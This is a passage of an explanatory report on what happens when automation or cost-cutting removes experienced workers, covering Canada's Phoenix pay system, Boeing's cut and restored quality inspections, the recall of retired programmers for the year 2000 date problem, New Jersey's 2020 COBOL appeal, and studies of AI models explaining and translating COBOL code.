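The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) explains why the software was so poor. In 2012 IBM, the main contractor, estimated that Phoenix would cost $274 million to build and introduce, but the approved budget was $155 million. The executives in charge removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including the processing of retroactive pay, instead of asking for more money. Auditors examined 111 of the functions that advisors were supposed to have at the launch and found 30 missing. A fifth of the rest had failed their tests, and nobody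 had retested them. The executives had also cancelled a trial run with one department in June 2015, because Phoenix still had major defects and postponing the trial would have delayed the launch.

The government based its staffing plan on what Phoenix was originally going to do, then bought a reduced version. Each missing function left more work for advisors, but the plan for 550 staff in Miramichi never changed. The remaining advisors were also shut out of parts of the system for about five working days in every ten. The department did this because entering certain data while Phoenix was calculating pay caused errors.

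The experts could also have helped before the launch. The department never completed the final round of testing by pay advisors, and Goss Gilroy heard that it had hardly consulted them on the combined effect of so many manual workarounds. An advisor who processed acting pay every day could have pointed out that most of it arrived late.

Late and inaccurate paperwork from other departments was another cause. Phoenix was designed to receive information about new employees on their first day, but in early 2017 requests for them arrived 8 to 10 days later on average. The 2017 *Root Cause Analysis on Phoenix Issues*, by the government's Interdepartmental Analysis Working Group, attributed Phoenix's problems to a combination of awkward software design, badly connected procedures and poor training. More advisors in Miramichi could have processed late forms sooner, but they would not have made managers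 elsewhere fill them in on time.

Officials now put most of the blame on making both changes at once. In May 2026 deputy minister Arianne Reza told a parliamentary committee that underestimating the task of doing so led to the failure, according to a House of Commons transcript. The Government of Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* lists several faults, including that the project "reduced capacity too early". Goss Gilroy proposed a different order: simplify working practices, introduce the new software with an experienced workforce, cut posts only as the software was shown to save work, and move to a central office last.

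The notices also made it harder to delay the launch. They took effect on 1 April 2016, and postponing them would have broken an agreement with the unions unless the government got an exception at the highest level. By the time testing revealed serious defects, the government had already committed to losing the staff who could have kept the old system running.

### Departments that kept their advisors

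The 55 departments and agencies that kept their own advisors used the same software, so comparing them with the 46 that didn't could help separate the two causes. But the 55 also had far more advisors for their size. Going by the working group's staff numbers for March 2017, each of their 800 advisors served about 110 employees, while each of the Pay Centre's original 460 would have served about 390.

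The audits do not show whether departments that used the Pay Centre fared better or worse than those with their own advisors. The Auditor General's figures for outstanding requests cover only departments that used the Pay Centre, because the others had no such data. Another government body began collecting this data in spring 2017 but had not finished by the end of the audit. The error rate rose across all departments, but the published figures do not separate the two groups.

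The little evidence available suggests that keeping advisors did not prevent trouble. The auditors looked closely at seven departments, two of which ran their own pay, and all seven struggled to give Phoenix accurate information on time. That finding covers the information going into the system, not how quickly experienced advisors corrected mistakes afterwards, which is where they would have been most useful. The working group also analysed a fault in handling overpayments that affected the six organisations using a particular kind of connection to Phoenix. These organisations had about 63,500 employees in total, and all six had kept their advisors.

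Even full figures would not settle whether losing advisors did harm, because employees served by the Pay Centre and those outside it differed in other ways. Most of those outside it worked for organisations with their own personnel systems, which exchanged data with Phoenix differently. The strongest evidence of harm is therefore the growth of the backlog before the launch, together with what advisors and managers told Goss Gilroy.

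### Ten years of repairs

By the pay department's count, the number of outstanding transactions peaked at about 635,000 in January 2018. It fell to 261,000 by March 2021, but a year and a half later it had risen to 409,000. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Human resources and pay* (2022) attributed the increase to a larger workforce and more requests per employee. The department was still short of experienced staff. It was giving the most complex cases to its most experienced employees, and hoped to hire 525 people that year.

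The Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System*, published in March 2026, reported a backlog of 233,653 transactions affecting 133,619 employees on 30 September 2025. Two-thirds of the transactions were more than a year old, and 7 percent were more than six years old. Old cases are likely to be the hardest to repair, because an advisor has to work out what someone should have earned under rules that may have changed several times since.

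The number has fallen since, though not steadily. The department's monthly figures, which it compiles differently from the Auditor General's, fell from 327,000 in April 2025 to 206,000 in March 2026. They then rose to 214,000 in April, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Feds extend 800 term contracts*. The department had aimed to clear all cases more than a year old by March 2026 but still had 92,000 of them. In early 2025 PSAC, the main federal union, complained in *Government downplays Phoenix pay system failures while workers continue to suffer* that promises of AI and automation had left the backlog "virtually untouched". That description is now out of date, because the backlog fell by more than a third over the following year.

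Staff still process most pay transactions manually, although Public Services and Procurement Canada has used programs since 2021 to carry out repetitive steps in place of an advisor. The monthly figures in the department's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026) add up to about 1.49 million processed transactions for the year to March 2026. Staff handled 1.14 million of them manually, and automation handled the other 23 percent, a share that did not grow during the year. Automation has been more successful at absorbing extra work. Between 2019 and 2022, transactions received rose by 22 percent, but those needing manual processing rose by only 7 percent. The department is now considering AI to automate more cases.

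This time, the department is also keeping its pay advisors. It has extended the contracts of 750 to 800 temporary staff at the Pay Centre, most of them advisors, until the end of December 2026. It has $36 million for extra capacity because the government plans to cut about 30,000 public service posts, and each departure requires severance and other pay changes.

These figures suggest that automation can create more than a temporary need for recalled experts. The 2016 appeal asked retirees to return for three to four months, but a decade later the Pay Centre still depends on hundreds of temporary staff. The department estimates the cost of Phoenix at about $4.8 billion, according to Canadian HR Reporter, which equals almost 70 years of the savings the government had expected. However, some of that money would have been spent on running any payroll, and most of the rest paid for new staff and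 better software, not for retirees.

There is also some evidence that the pay problems have eased. The department says that pay was 98.4 percent accurate in 2025, and that late or incorrect entries by other departments cause most of the remaining errors. It does not explain how it calculates the accuracy rate, so comparing it with 2017, when 51 percent of employees had pay errors, may overstate the improvement.

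The government is preparing to replace Phoenix with Dayforce, another commercial system, at an estimated cost of more than $4.2 billion. In January 2026 it shortened the schedule by three years, so the move would finish in about 2031. The nuclear safety regulator, the pay department and the government's computing agency are due to move first, in 2027 to 2028. Dayforce will need nine add-ons to handle requirements such as acting and retroactive pay, whereas Phoenix has hundreds of customisations.

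The Auditor General warned that errors could carry over into Dayforce unless advisors clear the backlog first. The advisors have concentrated on the organisations that will move to Dayforce earliest. Between April and September 2025, the backlog fell by 61 percent at the computing agency and 44 percent at the pay department, but by only 21 percent elsewhere. She recommended that the department check whether this approach would harm the organisations moving later, whose employees are waiting for the same advisors.

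## Boeing's removed and restored quality inspections

In January 2019 Boeing announced a plan to cut thousands of checks on its airliners and up to 900 of the inspectors who did them. By May 2021 it was restoring checks and bringing back laid-off inspectors. Boeing did this under pressure from a trade union and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, while Ford and the Canadian government looked for experienced people on their own initiative.

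### A second person for every job

Building an airliner takes tens of thousands of separate jobs. Traditionally, a mechanic does each job, and a quality inspector then checks it and signs a record that it is complete and correct. Inspectors check things such as wiring connections, the size of drilled holes, the tightness of nuts, and whether anyone has left debris in a space that a panel is about to cover (Gates 2019, *Boeing revamps quality control*).

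Ernesto Gonzalez-Beltran, Boeing's vice president of quality, had spent most of his career in the car industry and wanted Boeing to work more like a carmaker. Under his plan, called Quality Transformation, mechanics would do each job right the first time, so fewer jobs would need inspection. Boeing used the name Verification Optimization for the part that removed inspections.

New tools were one reason Boeing gave for removing quality inspections. Where the wing of a 787 meets the fuselage, mechanics fill small gaps with shims, thin pieces of metal cut to fit. Mechanics used to find the size of each gap by trial and error and write it in a ledger. The new tool, an electronic ribbon that they slid into the gap, sent a measurement for each of 120 bolts straight to the workshop that made the shims. Inspectors kept checking every aircraft until Boeing's data showed few defects, then checked only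 occasionally. Boeing was also introducing a wrench that signalled when a nut was tight enough and tracked whether the mechanic had missed one.

Redesigned parts also made some inspections less necessary. For example, Boeing changed some electrical connectors so that nobody could plug them into the wrong place.

Many of the changes involved no new technology. Mechanics would confirm their own work, and inspectors would look at one part in 100 or 1,000 instead of all of them. Two inspectors told Gates anonymously that Boeing had already dropped some checks in some areas, including the final look before mechanics close up a space and a check of the bolts on a fixture for lifting fuselage panels. Boeing had added the bolt check after a crane almost dropped a panel on the people below. The case is therefore as much about trusting people to check their own work as about trusting machines.

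### Was inspection only 87 percent effective?

Gonzalez-Beltran said that Boeing's data showed inspections were "at best 87 percent effective" at spotting defects. He did not explain how Boeing measured this rate. Measuring it is difficult because someone has to find the defects that the inspectors missed.

Even if the figure is right, it does not by itself support removing inspections. Suppose mechanics make 100 mistakes and inspectors catch 87, leaving 13. Without inspectors, mechanics would have to make 87 percent fewer mistakes to match that. An internal Boeing chart that Gates obtained showed that recorded defects per aircraft had fallen by 20 percent in 2018, a drop that would leave 80 mistakes in this example.

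This calculation makes Boeing's plan look worse than it was. Boeing said it was removing inspections only from "stable" processes, where defects were already rare, and later checks on the assembly line would find some of the defects that were missed. Mechanics may also take more care when nobody will inspect their work, as Gonzalez-Beltran expected. One of the anonymous inspectors expected the opposite, because a mechanic who does the same job every day gets into a routine and stops seeing mistakes.

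Speed was another motive. In talking points for its managers, Boeing noted that a mechanic who verified his own work would not have to wait for an inspector.

### Fewer defects or fewer records

Boeing had just over 3,000 inspectors in its plants around Puget Sound, in Washington State. It said it would cut about 450 positions in 2019 and might cut as many again in 2020. The inspectors and mechanics there belong to District 751 of the International Association of Machinists and Aerospace Workers (IAM). Tully (2024) reports in *Boeing braces for battle—with its own union* that, by the union's count, Boeing removed 3,200 of the 14,300 inspections on each 737 MAX between 2017 and 2019, a cut of 22 percent.

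The union, IAM District 751, did not believe the data that Boeing used to justify the cuts. Its monthly newspaper, *Aero Mechanic* (2019), reported that managers had for years encouraged inspectors to get defects fixed informally, without writing them up. Those defects would be missing from the data, so the process would look stable. The union had jobs to protect, but an FAA decision gave its account some support. In December 2018 the agency upheld a whistleblower's complaint that Boeing employees had reworked faulty wiring without recording the work, after inspectors had already accepted the wiring. Gonzalez-Beltran called such cases isolated.

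Boeing also had figures that did not depend on the inspectors' paperwork, because auditors from a separate department watched mechanics do a random sample of jobs. In the last three months of 2018, they watched 1,200 of the 60,000 jobs that connect an aircraft's parts electrically so that a lightning strike can pass out through a wingtip or the tail without starting a fire. Gates reports in *Citing audit, Boeing quality inspectors question job cuts* that mechanics did 93 percent of the jobs correctly, short of the required 95. The true share may have been lower, since people tend to be more careful when watched.

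Boeing's rules then required inspectors to resume checking every job of this kind until ten aircraft in a row had met the standard, which would take months. A Boeing spokesman said the sampling had worked as designed because it had found the problem. That is fair, but the remedy relied on the inspectors and would have been much harder to apply if Boeing had already let them go.

### The union and the regulator

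The FAA had been objecting to similar changes for years. According to a staff memorandum from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, *Preliminary Information from the Subcommittee’s Inquiry into Boeing’s Safety and Quality Practices* (2024), the agency complained in 2016 about a Boeing policy that let production workers accept the results of certain tests themselves. In November 2017 it sent Gonzalez-Beltran three letters. In one, it distinguished an inspection, in which somebody physically examines the aircraft, from a "verification", which uses data to show indirectly that the work is right. The FAA wrote that replacing inspections with verifications was "not acceptable". Boeing promised in January 2018 to revise its instructions. A year later Gonzalez-Beltran told Gates that the FAA "endorse and understand" what Boeing was doing.

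In April 2019 the union won a role in reviewing the cuts. Its president, Jon Holden, appointed seven experienced quality specialists as full-time representatives. They could see Boeing's data for every area that had lost inspections or was about to lose them, make spot checks, and propose restoring inspections. According to Tully, Boeing promised to restore an inspection if the union showed that removing it had hurt quality. The union could also take its objections to the FAA without Boeing reviewing them first.

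In the second half of 2020, the representatives made four complaints to the FAA's hotline, covering ten cases in which Boeing had replaced an inspection with a mechanic's sign-off or random sampling. The FAA ruled on 18 May 2021 and, according to Tully, found against Boeing in every case. It told Boeing that the company had given inspection work to production staff without the right training or certification, and that it had no process for deciding when a business reason justified removing a mandatory inspection. An FAA official later told accident investigators that the agency had not minded who did the inspecting, but that the people Boeing newly assigned to it "were not at the same level of skill as their predecessors".

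The FAA also objected to inspectors accepting functional tests, the final checks on systems such as flaps and hydraulics, from documents alone. It argued that inspectors who did not watch a test could not verify the information someone else had collected. The same argument applies to some of the smart tools. An electronic ribbon may measure a gap and transmit the result without error, but an inspector cannot tell from the number whether the mechanic put the ribbon in the right place.

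The ruling concerned training, authority and procedure. It did not establish how many more defects had left the factory because of the cuts, and neither Boeing nor the union has published a comparison that would. Boeing began finding gaps in 787 fuselages in 2020, and the problem nearly stopped 787 deliveries until August 2022. Boeing had removed in-person inspections for most shimming by then, but this does not show that an inspector would have caught the gaps.

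The FAA probably needed the union's help to find the ten cases, because union members worked on every shift and knew which checks Boeing had removed. *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), an audit by the US transport department's inspector general, found that FAA inspectors seldom visited outside the weekday first shift. They had more than 6,800 final assembly processes to oversee on the 737 and 787 alone. The FAA's computer system also could not identify repeat violations, which may help to explain why Boeing could make much the same changes several times.

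### Laid off or reassigned

On 24 May 2021, six days after the FAA's letter, IAM District 751 announced that Boeing was reinstating inspections, "which resulted in the recall of many of our laid-off inspectors". The union did not say how many. It credited its own representatives and did not mention the FAA's ruling. Some of the reversal had come earlier; by the union's account, Boeing had restored inspections on thousands of precisely drilled holes the previous autumn.

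Boeing's account differs. In 2019 Gonzalez-Beltran said displaced inspectors would move to other work and he foresaw no job losses. Tully's example of that work is tracing the root causes of defects. In January 2024 Boeing said it "did not reduce these (900) inspector roles" and had reinstated any checks it removed (Gates, 2024, *Boeing to add more inspectors and let airlines oversee factory work*). Gates also reported that Boeing never carried out the planned job cuts.

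The strongest statement on the other side is in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *New Details of Boeing’s Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024), which states that Boeing eliminated 900 quality inspectors in 2019 and 2020. Its source is an earlier memorandum by the same staff, which cited Gates's 2019 report of what Boeing intended to do, so the statement is not independent evidence that Boeing did it.

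Boeing and the union may both be right. The pandemic brought large job cuts, and in June 2020 IAM District 751's *Aero Mechanic* (2020) advised members facing layoff. Boeing could have laid off inspectors because airlines had stopped taking aircraft, and still truthfully say that it had not abolished 900 roles under the 2019 plan. If so, the inspectors would have returned partly because Boeing restored the checks and partly because production was recovering. The union's statement does not distinguish between these reasons.

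The returning inspectors had not been away for long. Anyone laid off in the pandemic had been gone for about a year, and anyone displaced by the plan announced in late 2018 had been gone for at most two and a half. They had little to relearn because they were returning to the same kinds of aircraft and much the same checks. By contrast, a payroll advisor who returned to the Canadian government had to use software she might never have used before. Boeing's experience suggests that recall works quickly while people's skills are fresh, but it is weak evidence about recalling someone after ten years.

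### Rebuilding after 6,000 departures

The inspectors rejoined a workforce that had lost many of its most experienced people. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes that killed 346 people, and the pandemic followed a year later. Many veteran machinists accepted retirement packages. Between 2019 and 2021, about 6,000 union members left, reducing the union's membership at Boeing by almost a fifth, to around 27,000. Tully does not say how many of them were inspectors.

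When production picked up, Boeing hired quickly, taking on 3,500 machinists in 2023 alone. Elizabeth Lund, its senior vice president for quality, told investigators that more and more of the recruits had "no aerospace experience whatsoever". A company spokesperson told Tully that Boeing had lost a lot of institutional knowledge, especially in quality compliance.

Losing veteran mechanics makes an inspector's job harder even if no inspector leaves, because beginners make more mistakes. The veterans had also taught the newcomers. Sam Mohawk, a Boeing quality investigator who became a whistleblower, alleged that reports of faulty parts at his storage area in the Renton plant had risen by 300 percent since before the grounding. Bringing back laid-off inspectors could restore the second signature on a job, but it would not replace the retired mechanics who used to get the job right the first time.

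In January 2024, five years after planning to cut its inspectors by almost a third, Boeing (2024) announced that it had increased their number by 20 percent since 2019. Tully puts the new total at around 3,600, which is 20 percent more than 3,000. The number clearly rose, but the total is uncertain because the 3,000 inspectors worked around Puget Sound, while Boeing's percentage covered its whole commercial aircraft division.

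Audit capacity also depends on each inspector's workload. John Barnett, a former Boeing quality manager, testified that at the Puget Sound plants, where he worked until 2010, one inspector covered nine mechanics and already had a busy day. He said he had seen one inspector trying to cover 50 to 100 mechanics at Boeing's South Carolina plant. Time pressure also matters. In a Boeing survey of about 2,100 production staff in May 2024, only 47 percent agreed that schedule pressure did not cause their team to lower its standards.

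Long experience is not always a safeguard either, because experienced workers can pass on bad habits, and an inspector who has worked beside them for years may no longer notice. During a special audit in early 2024, FAA staff watched a mechanic check a gap at an aircraft door with a one-inch piece of a ruler that he kept in his wallet. The proper ruler was too long for the space. He had used the piece for at least three years, said the other door mechanics did the same, and was teaching the method to a trainee. The inspector on the job had seen him do it. The mechanic knew something was wrong, since he said mechanics had told managers that they lacked the correct tool.

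### The door-plug accident

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening that some airlines use for an extra exit. Eight people had minor injuries. The accident renewed attention to Boeing's 2019 plan, but the official investigation did not name the removed inspections as the cause.

*In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that workers at Renton had opened the door plug in September 2023 so that others could repair some rivets. Someone then closed it without its four securing bolts. Boeing's procedures still required a written record whenever anyone disturbed finished work, and that record would have called for an inspection. Nobody made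 the record, so no inspector knew that the inspection was due. An inspector later signed off the area, but he checked only the faults listed in the paperwork.

The NTSB blamed inadequate training, guidance and oversight by Boeing, and named weak enforcement by the FAA as a contributing factor. It also criticised how Boeing had managed the declining experience of its workforce. The only member of the door team with experience of opening a plug was on leave that day. Investigators interviewed five team members, of whom one had about 25 years' experience with 737 doors and the other four had less than two years. Newcomers learned on the job, but they rarely had a chance to learn this task. According to records, plugs were opened on six aircraft between the start of 2022 and September 2023, at a plant that built at least 30 aircraft a month.

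In this case, workers did not develop the skills they needed, even though no automation was involved. They did the work too rarely to learn it by doing it, and Boeing had no list of the tasks that a trainee needed to have practised. The instructions for deciding whether to make a record were more than 50 pages long.

Boeing's response to the accident supports one part of its 2019 argument. The company designed a plug whose bolts, when removed, hang from cords in plain view. Extra catches prevent anyone from fitting the cabin wall panel over an unsecured plug. Like the redesigned electrical connectors, these features make the mistake hard to commit or easy to see, even when the experienced person is on leave.

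### Checks that remain in dispute

Lund told investigators that Boeing was "undoing much of what was done" under Verification Optimization, and that the company had not properly considered the risks at the time. The FAA told Senate staff that Boeing had completed the corrective action the agency required after the 2021 ruling. A whistleblower believed that Boeing had restored many inspections but that some processes still had none. That conflicts with Boeing's statement that it had reinstated every check it removed.

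Nobody re-inspected the aircraft that Boeing built after it removed the inspections and before it restored them. The FAA took no action on those already in service, and Lloyd Catlin, a union representative, complained about this at an NTSB hearing in August 2024. Returning inspectors can examine the next aircraft on the line, but panels now cover much of what they would have checked on the earlier ones.

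Boeing has not returned to having a second person check everything. Its quality department must now assess the risk before Boeing gives an inspection to production staff, and somebody else must approve the result. In some workshops that make parts and smaller assemblies, workers still inspect their own work. The FAA acknowledged that this creates an inherent conflict of interest, but thought self-inspection could succeed with the right training and surveillance.

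Boeing and the union still disagree about what counts as an inspection. In June 2024 Boeing revised an instruction to let inspectors base their decisions on data collected by mechanics or by specialised equipment. The FAA approved the new wording, but Catlin argued that it had rejected the same idea four times between 2017 and 2021. According to the Herald, he believed most union members could not define the difference between an inspection and a verification.

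Boeing is also introducing new tools while people continue to do inspections. In late 2025 Chokshi watched about a dozen workers at Renton search an arriving 737 fuselage for defects before assembly began. Boeing's *Engineers use photo-driven AI to simplify part validation* (2025) describes a device that Boeing introduced at Renton and Everett in January 2024 to read text from photographs. Boeing's engineers spent weeks on the factory floor developing it with the inspectors who would use it. One aim was to reduce the number of devices an inspector has to carry.

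## Retired programmers and the year 2000 date problem

In spring 1998 the United States government began bringing back retired programmers to repair date calculations in its computer systems. It knew what the fault was and that it would take effect on 1 January 2000, so it could arrange the recall 21 months ahead. Ford, Boeing and the Canadian government acted only after something had gone wrong, and Canada's appeal to retired pay advisors came five months after Phoenix went live.

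The programmers also differed from the pay advisors in that no machine had taken over their work. They had built the automated systems themselves and then retired, often without fully documenting how the programs worked.

### Subtracting 65 from 00

For several decades programmers saved storage space by recording only the last two digits of a year, so that 97 stood for 1997. A program using two-digit years to calculate the age in 2000 of someone born in 1965 would get 00 − 65 = −65 instead of 2000 − 1965 = 35. It might then reject the person as not yet born or, if it stored ages without a minus sign, record 65 and offer a 35-year-old a pension. The General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal agencies, gave the example in *Social Security Administration* (2000) of a pensioner born in 1925. A computer could calculate her age in 2000 as −25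 and treat her as ineligible for benefits she was already receiving.

Correcting a date was easy once somebody had found it. Route Fifty's *Test of year 2000 puts administrators on the line* (1998) called the technical solution "elementary". Programmers could expand the year to four digits, or they could use *windowing*, which keeps two digits but interprets them using a base year. With a base of 1930, for example, 65 means 1965 and 00 means 2000, so subtracting one from the other correctly gives 35. But 25 means 2025, so a pensioner born in 1925 is treated as not yet born. To choose a base year, a programmer had to know whose dates were in the file. A quicker fix was to set the computer's clock back 28 years, the interval after which dates fall on the same days of the week.

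The laborious part was finding the dates among millions of lines of code, much of it in COBOL, a business programming language designed in 1959. A search for the word "date" finds only the fields labelled that way, and a programmer might have put the year inside a longer account number. GAO noted that many government systems were 20 to 25 years old, used many different languages and lacked full documentation. Someone who had written a program might remember where it handled dates and which other programs relied on them. Much of this knowledge was not tacit, since the programmers could have written it down at the time.

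Nobody seems to have measured how much faster the original programmers were. Their advantage must have varied, because old COBOL systems have often been changed extensively without their original developers, as *Enhancing COBOL Code Explanations* (2025) points out. A programmer returning to such a system would have had to learn other people's changes before repairing it.

### Full pay and a full pension

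Retired civil servants who went back to work for the government normally had their pay reduced because of their pensions, and retired regular military officers who did so lost part of their pensions. On 30 March 1998 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's personnel agency, offered to waive both reductions for work on the date problem. Lachance (1998) set out the terms in *Staffing to Resolve the Year 2000 Computer Conversion*. An agency had to request authority to use the waivers and then approve each retiree individually. The personnel office promised to answer requests by the next business day. The waivers covered only temporary computer jobs on the conversion and would expire by 31 March 2000, three months after the date change, unless an agency justified a longer period.

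Retirees could return to work starting in April. In June the personnel office also let agencies exclude critical posts from their early retirement offers, so that agencies cutting staff would not lose the people they needed to fix the date problem.

By May at least eight agencies were looking for retirees to fill at least 365 posts, according to Nextgov's *Retired programmers lured back by Y2K work*. They were the departments of Agriculture, Education, Health and Human Services, Interior, Labor and State, the General Services Administration, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS invited 200 recent retirees to apply for a few dozen posts. Its project director, John Yost, said former employees already knew its techniques and would not need training. By August, 11 executive departments had obtained waivers, according to Route Fifty's *Call it a comeback for 2000 crackerjack*. Neither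 article gives the number of posts that retirees filled.

Thomas Copfler was one of the first retired programmers to return. He was 57 and had retired six months earlier from the National Finance Center in New Orleans, which processed pay for 450,000 government employees. He had planned to build a house and grow blueberries, but clearing the land would cost more than he and his wife had budgeted. The centre offered him his old salary of $71,000 on top of his full pension. Lockheed Martin, a government contractor, had offered about $10 an hour less than he used to earn. Edgar McManus, who ran the centre's repair effort and had worked with Copfler for 26 years, said Copfler had built many of its applications.

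McManus also rehired Kathryn Guion, a former head of the database branch who had taken early retirement in 1995, to manage the validation of all the centre's mainframe code. She told Route Fifty that she organised the checking but did not do it herself, and that the centre kept the supporting documents on CD-ROM so that the work could pass an audit. Guion had already been coming back for a few months every year at reduced pay. She and Copfler therefore had little time to forget anything, so their return is weak evidence of how well someone would cope after a decade away.

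Working conditions were an obstacle as well as pay. William Payson, who ran an online job bank with 10,000 CVs from retirees with COBOL or related skills, told Nextgov that the retirees had trouble finding work. They wanted to work part-time from home, while most employers wanted them full-time on site. This mismatch may explain part of the apparent shortage of programmers.

### A shortage of unknown size

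GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (October 1998) reported that 13 of 24 large agencies and 10 of 41 small ones had expressed concern about finding staff for the repair. The Justice Department had trouble hiring COBOL programmers, and one farm agency had lost 28 of its 403 computer staff in six months. But most of the evidence was anecdotal. Agencies wrote that they had "some problems" without giving numbers, and they attributed delays in only six critical systems to staffing. GAO concluded that "the full extent and severity" of the problem was not known, and that it was too early to tell whether measures such as the waivers had solved it.

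Route Fifty's *Agencies suffer an IT worker drought, GAO says* opened with the stronger claim that agencies could not find people to do the work, though it gave GAO's caveat further down. It also quoted a spokesman for the president's council on the conversion, who said the predicted problems had not appeared. Three of the eight agencies seeking retirees in May (Education, Health and Human Services, and the General Services Administration) were on GAO's list of agencies reporting no staffing problem. They may have wanted retirees only for convenience, or the waivers may already have helped them.

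The best-documented repair, at the Social Security Administration, relied mainly on staff who had never left. The agency recognised the problem in 1989 and had to review 308 critical systems with more than 35 million lines of code. In a December 1999 statement, it credited nearly 2,000 of its systems employees, including 700 programmers (Social Security Administration, 1999). That is almost twice as many programmers as the posts that the eight agencies wanted retirees to fill.

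Even this well-staffed agency missed errors that an automated tool later caught. By July 1999 the tool had found more than 1,500 date errors in systems the agency had already certified as repaired. Staff corrected them by December. Over the New Year weekend the agency found three minor faults: emails dated 1900, some message receipts showing the wrong century, and a report that dropped a zero from the year. It paid benefits as usual.

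Nobody can tell from the quiet New Year how much harm the faults would have done if they had not been repaired, or how much the retirees contributed. Social Security's experience suggests that an organisation that starts early and has a large permanent staff can manage with little help from recalled retirees. Both conditions depend on knowing the deadline, however, and an organisation does not know in advance when its automation will go wrong.

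### New Jersey asks for COBOL programmers

In April 2020, New Jersey governor Phil Murphy publicly asked for volunteers who knew COBOL. WHYY's *Why N.J. wants coders fluent in a 60-year-old language* reported that the pandemic had increased the state's unemployment claims by 1,600 percent in a week and that applicants could not get through to the website. The state's chief technology officer, Chris Rein, told WHYY that the challenge was handling the volume "rather than the specific language". New Jersey still employed people who knew COBOL.

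In *Built to Last* (2020), the historian of technology Mar Hicks argued that the governor had blamed the wrong software. Hicks wrote that later investigations traced the failures to the website where people filed claims. The website was written in Java, a much newer language, and the COBOL system behind it kept working. Scores of COBOL programmers offered to help, but the states did not accept their offers. Ad Hoc's *The problem might not be COBOL* (2020) also reported that New Jersey hired no COBOL programmers, and it blamed the state's online forms for the failures. Ad Hoc builds such forms for governments, so it had an interest in that diagnosis. Pennsylvania's experience fits Hicks's account, since its old mainframe handled the claims with extra capacity while its online portal crashed several times.

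Hicks also disputed the idea that COBOL experts had simply grown old and retired. To save money, states had laid off many of the people who maintained these systems, and plenty of younger programmers knew the language. Hicks thought the failures would very probably not have happened if those staff had stayed, but added that the staff would probably have needed their Java skills. This supports keeping people who know the whole system more than it supports keeping specialists in its oldest part.

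Some places did need COBOL programmers. Colorado had one full-time programmer maintaining its system and told The Verge that it was bringing another back for the pandemic work. Michigan Public (2020) reported that COBOL Cowboys, an association led by a 78-year-old programmer, kept a roster of 350 veterans for emergencies. With such a roster, an organisation that cannot predict its next failure could still know in advance whom to call.

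More recent evidence suggests that old systems did slow payments down. *COBOLing Together UI Benefits* (Navarrete, 2026) compared states that still used COBOL to process unemployment benefits with the 22 that had replaced it. Navarrete estimated that a COBOL system raised the share of claims delayed by more than 70 days by 2.1 percentage points. Before the pandemic, the COBOL states had a smaller share of such delays than the others. They struggled when claims surged and Congress changed the benefit rules, because programmers had to add the changes to old, tangled code, which in Wisconsin ran to about 8.6 million lines.

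Navarrete, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, uses COBOL as a marker of an old system, including its mainframe and awkward website, so his estimate does not show that the language itself was to blame. The COBOL states also leaned Democratic and were more cautious about the virus, and he tries to adjust for these differences. His findings are compatible with Hicks's, because a crashed website can stop people from filing claims, while code that is hard to change can delay payment to those who manage to file. New Jersey appealed for COBOL programmers without saying what it needed them to fix, but recalling experts works only if somebody has first worked out which expertise is missing.

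### Can AI read the old code instead?

AI models can now explain COBOL programs in plain English and translate them into newer languages, so an organisation might no longer need to find the author. Investors cut IBM's market value by $40 billion in response to an Anthropic blog post about reading COBOL with its coding tool, according to *Can Claude Code Really Understand COBOL Applications?* by Rosenbaum, who works for a competitor. Academic tests support more cautious conclusions, but most use models well behind the best available in late 2026.

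In *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization*, Colombo, Tokkar and colleagues (2026) had mainframe experts judge 30 AI-written summaries of COBOL code, of which the experts accepted 22. An automatic score, based on the model's confidence in its wording and how much of the code the summary covered, helped find the bad ones. Experts accepted 16 of the 17 summaries with high scores and none of the three with low scores. An organisation using this method would still send 43 percent of summaries to a person, and about one in 17 of the rest would contain a mistake that nobody checked for.

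The study is small and describes its sample inconsistently, referring to 100 pieces of code but reporting results for 30. Some of its researchers work for Infosys, an IT company that uses the method, so it is only partly independent. It tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, on a public demonstration program. Real business code is harder to study because companies rarely publish it, and *Spec2COBOLRot* (2026) argues that without realistic examples nobody can establish when to trust AI tools on such code.

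In *SEDCoT*, university researchers Entin, Gu and colleagues (2026) had four small, older models translate 319 short COBOL programs into C. They ran each translation on about 500 inputs and compared its output with the original program's. The models' unaided translations passed 29 to 39 percent of these tests on average. Automated testing and repair raised that to between 58 and 72 percent, but no translated program passed every test. Many inputs contained deliberately garbled text, so the tests were harsher than ordinary use. Some errors came from COBOL conventions. For example, the COBOL compiler in the study gives variables a starting value automatically, so a C translation has to set those values explicitly.

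Newer AI models are much better programmers. In *sudo L7* (2026), a test of work at the level of a senior software engineer, Claude Fable 5.2 passed about 52 percent of its attempts, 20 percentage points more than the earlier Fable 5.1. The test does not cover old code, but a gain that large between two versions makes results from 2024 models a poor guide to what AI can do with COBOL today. If the date problem arose now, AI could probably do most of the searching through code that agencies wanted retirees to do, and testers could check the repairs by setting the computers' clocks forward. The argument that recalling retirees is a temporary expense is therefore stronger for old software than for aircraft inspection, where someone has to look at a physical part.

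Checking the AI's work is still difficult. Colombo and colleagues could count the bad summaries only because people with at least 15 years of mainframe experience had written correct ones for comparison. Entin and colleagues avoided the need for such experts by treating the original program as the standard. That works when the aim is to reproduce what a program already does, but it cannot reveal a mistake in the original. A perfect translation of a program with two-digit years would pass every comparison and still calculate that someone born in 1965 was −65 years old in 2000.

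## An accounting firm whose staff forgot an automated task

In 2015 an accounting firm in Northern Europe stopped using a program that had handled one difficult task for seven years. The accountants responsible for the task still worked there, but they struggled to do it by hand. Ford and the Canadian government ran short of expertise largely because experienced people had left, whereas at this firm the skill faded even though most of the experienced staff had stayed.

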